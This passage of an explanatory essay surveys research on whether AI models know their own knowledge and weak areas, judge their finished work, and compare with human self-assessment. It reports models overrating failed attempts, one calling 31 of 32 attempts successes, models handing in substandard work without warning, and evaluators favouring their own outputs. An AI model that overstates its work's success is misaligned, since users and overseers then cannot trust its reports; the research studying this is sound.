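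Obscure trivia is hard for every model, so a model could raise its d′ by recognising hard questions, without access to what it has stored. An experiment with invented facts makes this explanation less likely. The researchers taught a smaller Qwen model half of a set of facts about fictional events, then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Since all the events were fictional, general difficulty can't easily explain how the model distinguished the facts it had learned from the rest.

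This seems to conflict with the failure to teach models their weak areas, but the two tasks differ. A question about a single fact can activate a signal, such as a familiar name, as soon as the model reads it. A weak area shows up only over many answers, and a model has no record of those. The training methods also differed. Kim and Moon trained their models directly on the correct forecasts. They point out that random variation and selection worked better than direct training for single facts, so that method might also work better for weak areas. Park and colleagues leave what a model can do, as opposed to what it knows, to future work.

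In *AwarenessBench*, a test of 15 abilities related to awareness, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) advise against training models for awareness alone. They worry about the unknown effects of a persistent self-image and of a human-level ability to monitor one's own thinking, and suggest treating improvements in these as warning signs. Training a model to admit that it doesn't know a fact is much narrower, but it also aims at better self-monitoring, so they would probably disagree with its proponents about how far to take it.

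### Judging finished work

Judging a finished attempt ought to be easier than forecasting, because the model can look at the result. To test this, Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each terminal task 32 times, then asked the three models to pick an attempt that had worked. On the easier set, a random pick would have been right 42% of the time and a perfect judge would have been right 85% of the time. GLM-5.2 was right 65% of the time, Tmax-9B 55% and Qwen3.5-9B 54%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had succeeded.

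Even much stronger models need to judge their own work, because it can fall short. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (17 November 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A model that overrates substandard work will hand it in without improving it or warning anyone.

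The forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reports that models grading text recognise and favour what they wrote themselves. A model with this preference may keep its own poor draft even when given a better one. A commenter on the post suggests this may happen because a model judges an answer by, in effect, answering the question again and comparing the two. If it also wrote the first answer, the two will usually agree, including when both are wrong. The commenter expects the same of people who return to mark their own work. The comment doesn't test this intuition, but it fits the shop whose agent and manager ran on the same model.

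### From images to text

Kim and Moon's results apply most directly to questions about images. A model may misperceive a picture without any sign that it has, and a picture can be blurred or too small, a problem with no close equivalent in text. The proprietary models they tested were not the most capable of late 2026, and ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. When Kim and Moon turned reasoning on for two open models, Gemma-4-31B picked the harder kind in 78% of pairs, up from 64%, and Qwen3.8-27B in 56%, up from 21%. Reasoning also made both models' forecasts less overconfident, but they still did no better than chance when asked directly which kind they would do better on.

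Some of the findings probably hold for text too. Overconfident forecasts appeared in both programming experiments, which involved no images. Kim and Moon also cite research on text models which found that a model's confidence in a single answer depends on difficulty that all models share. No comparable test has yet covered weak areas in text, such as hidden requirements, invented sayings and ritual politeness.

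Even a model that did well on such a test might not benefit in conversation. Kim and Moon named each kind and gave examples, whereas someone with a dirty car just asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash. To know to be careful, the model has to recognise that the question contains a hidden requirement, and recognising this is most of what it needs to do to answer correctly.

### How well people know themselves

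People are not reliable judges of themselves either. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Trent Cash and others that used trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. They also cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated and only a few are calibrated very well. Liu and colleagues note that students who do badly often overestimate themselves and prepare too little, though training and experience can help.

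In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that participants in the bottom quarter, who scored at the 12th percentile on average, placed themselves at the 62nd. In 2014, Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 analyses of earlier research and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their abilities and their performance. Kim and Moon did not put their questions to people, and their number can't be compared with this correlation, which mostly reflects differences between people rather than whether each person can tell which of their own abilities is weaker.

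AwarenessBench compared 36 high-school students, doctoral students and engineers with 18 models from 2025 or earlier. The lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition and by 50.6% on self-awareness, but the median model beat the highest-scoring group on social awareness.

The human lead in self-awareness is less impressive than it looks. Only two of the tasks behind it were suitable for people. One asked them to recognise their own writing, and the researchers fixed the human score at 100% after a pilot. The other used extremely hard science questions and gave participants credit for correctly judging whether they could answer. A high-school student who said they couldn't answer any of the questions, and got nearly all of them wrong, would score almost perfectly. Recognising that a graduate physics problem is too hard takes much less self-knowledge than recognising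 which of two familiar tasks one does worse.
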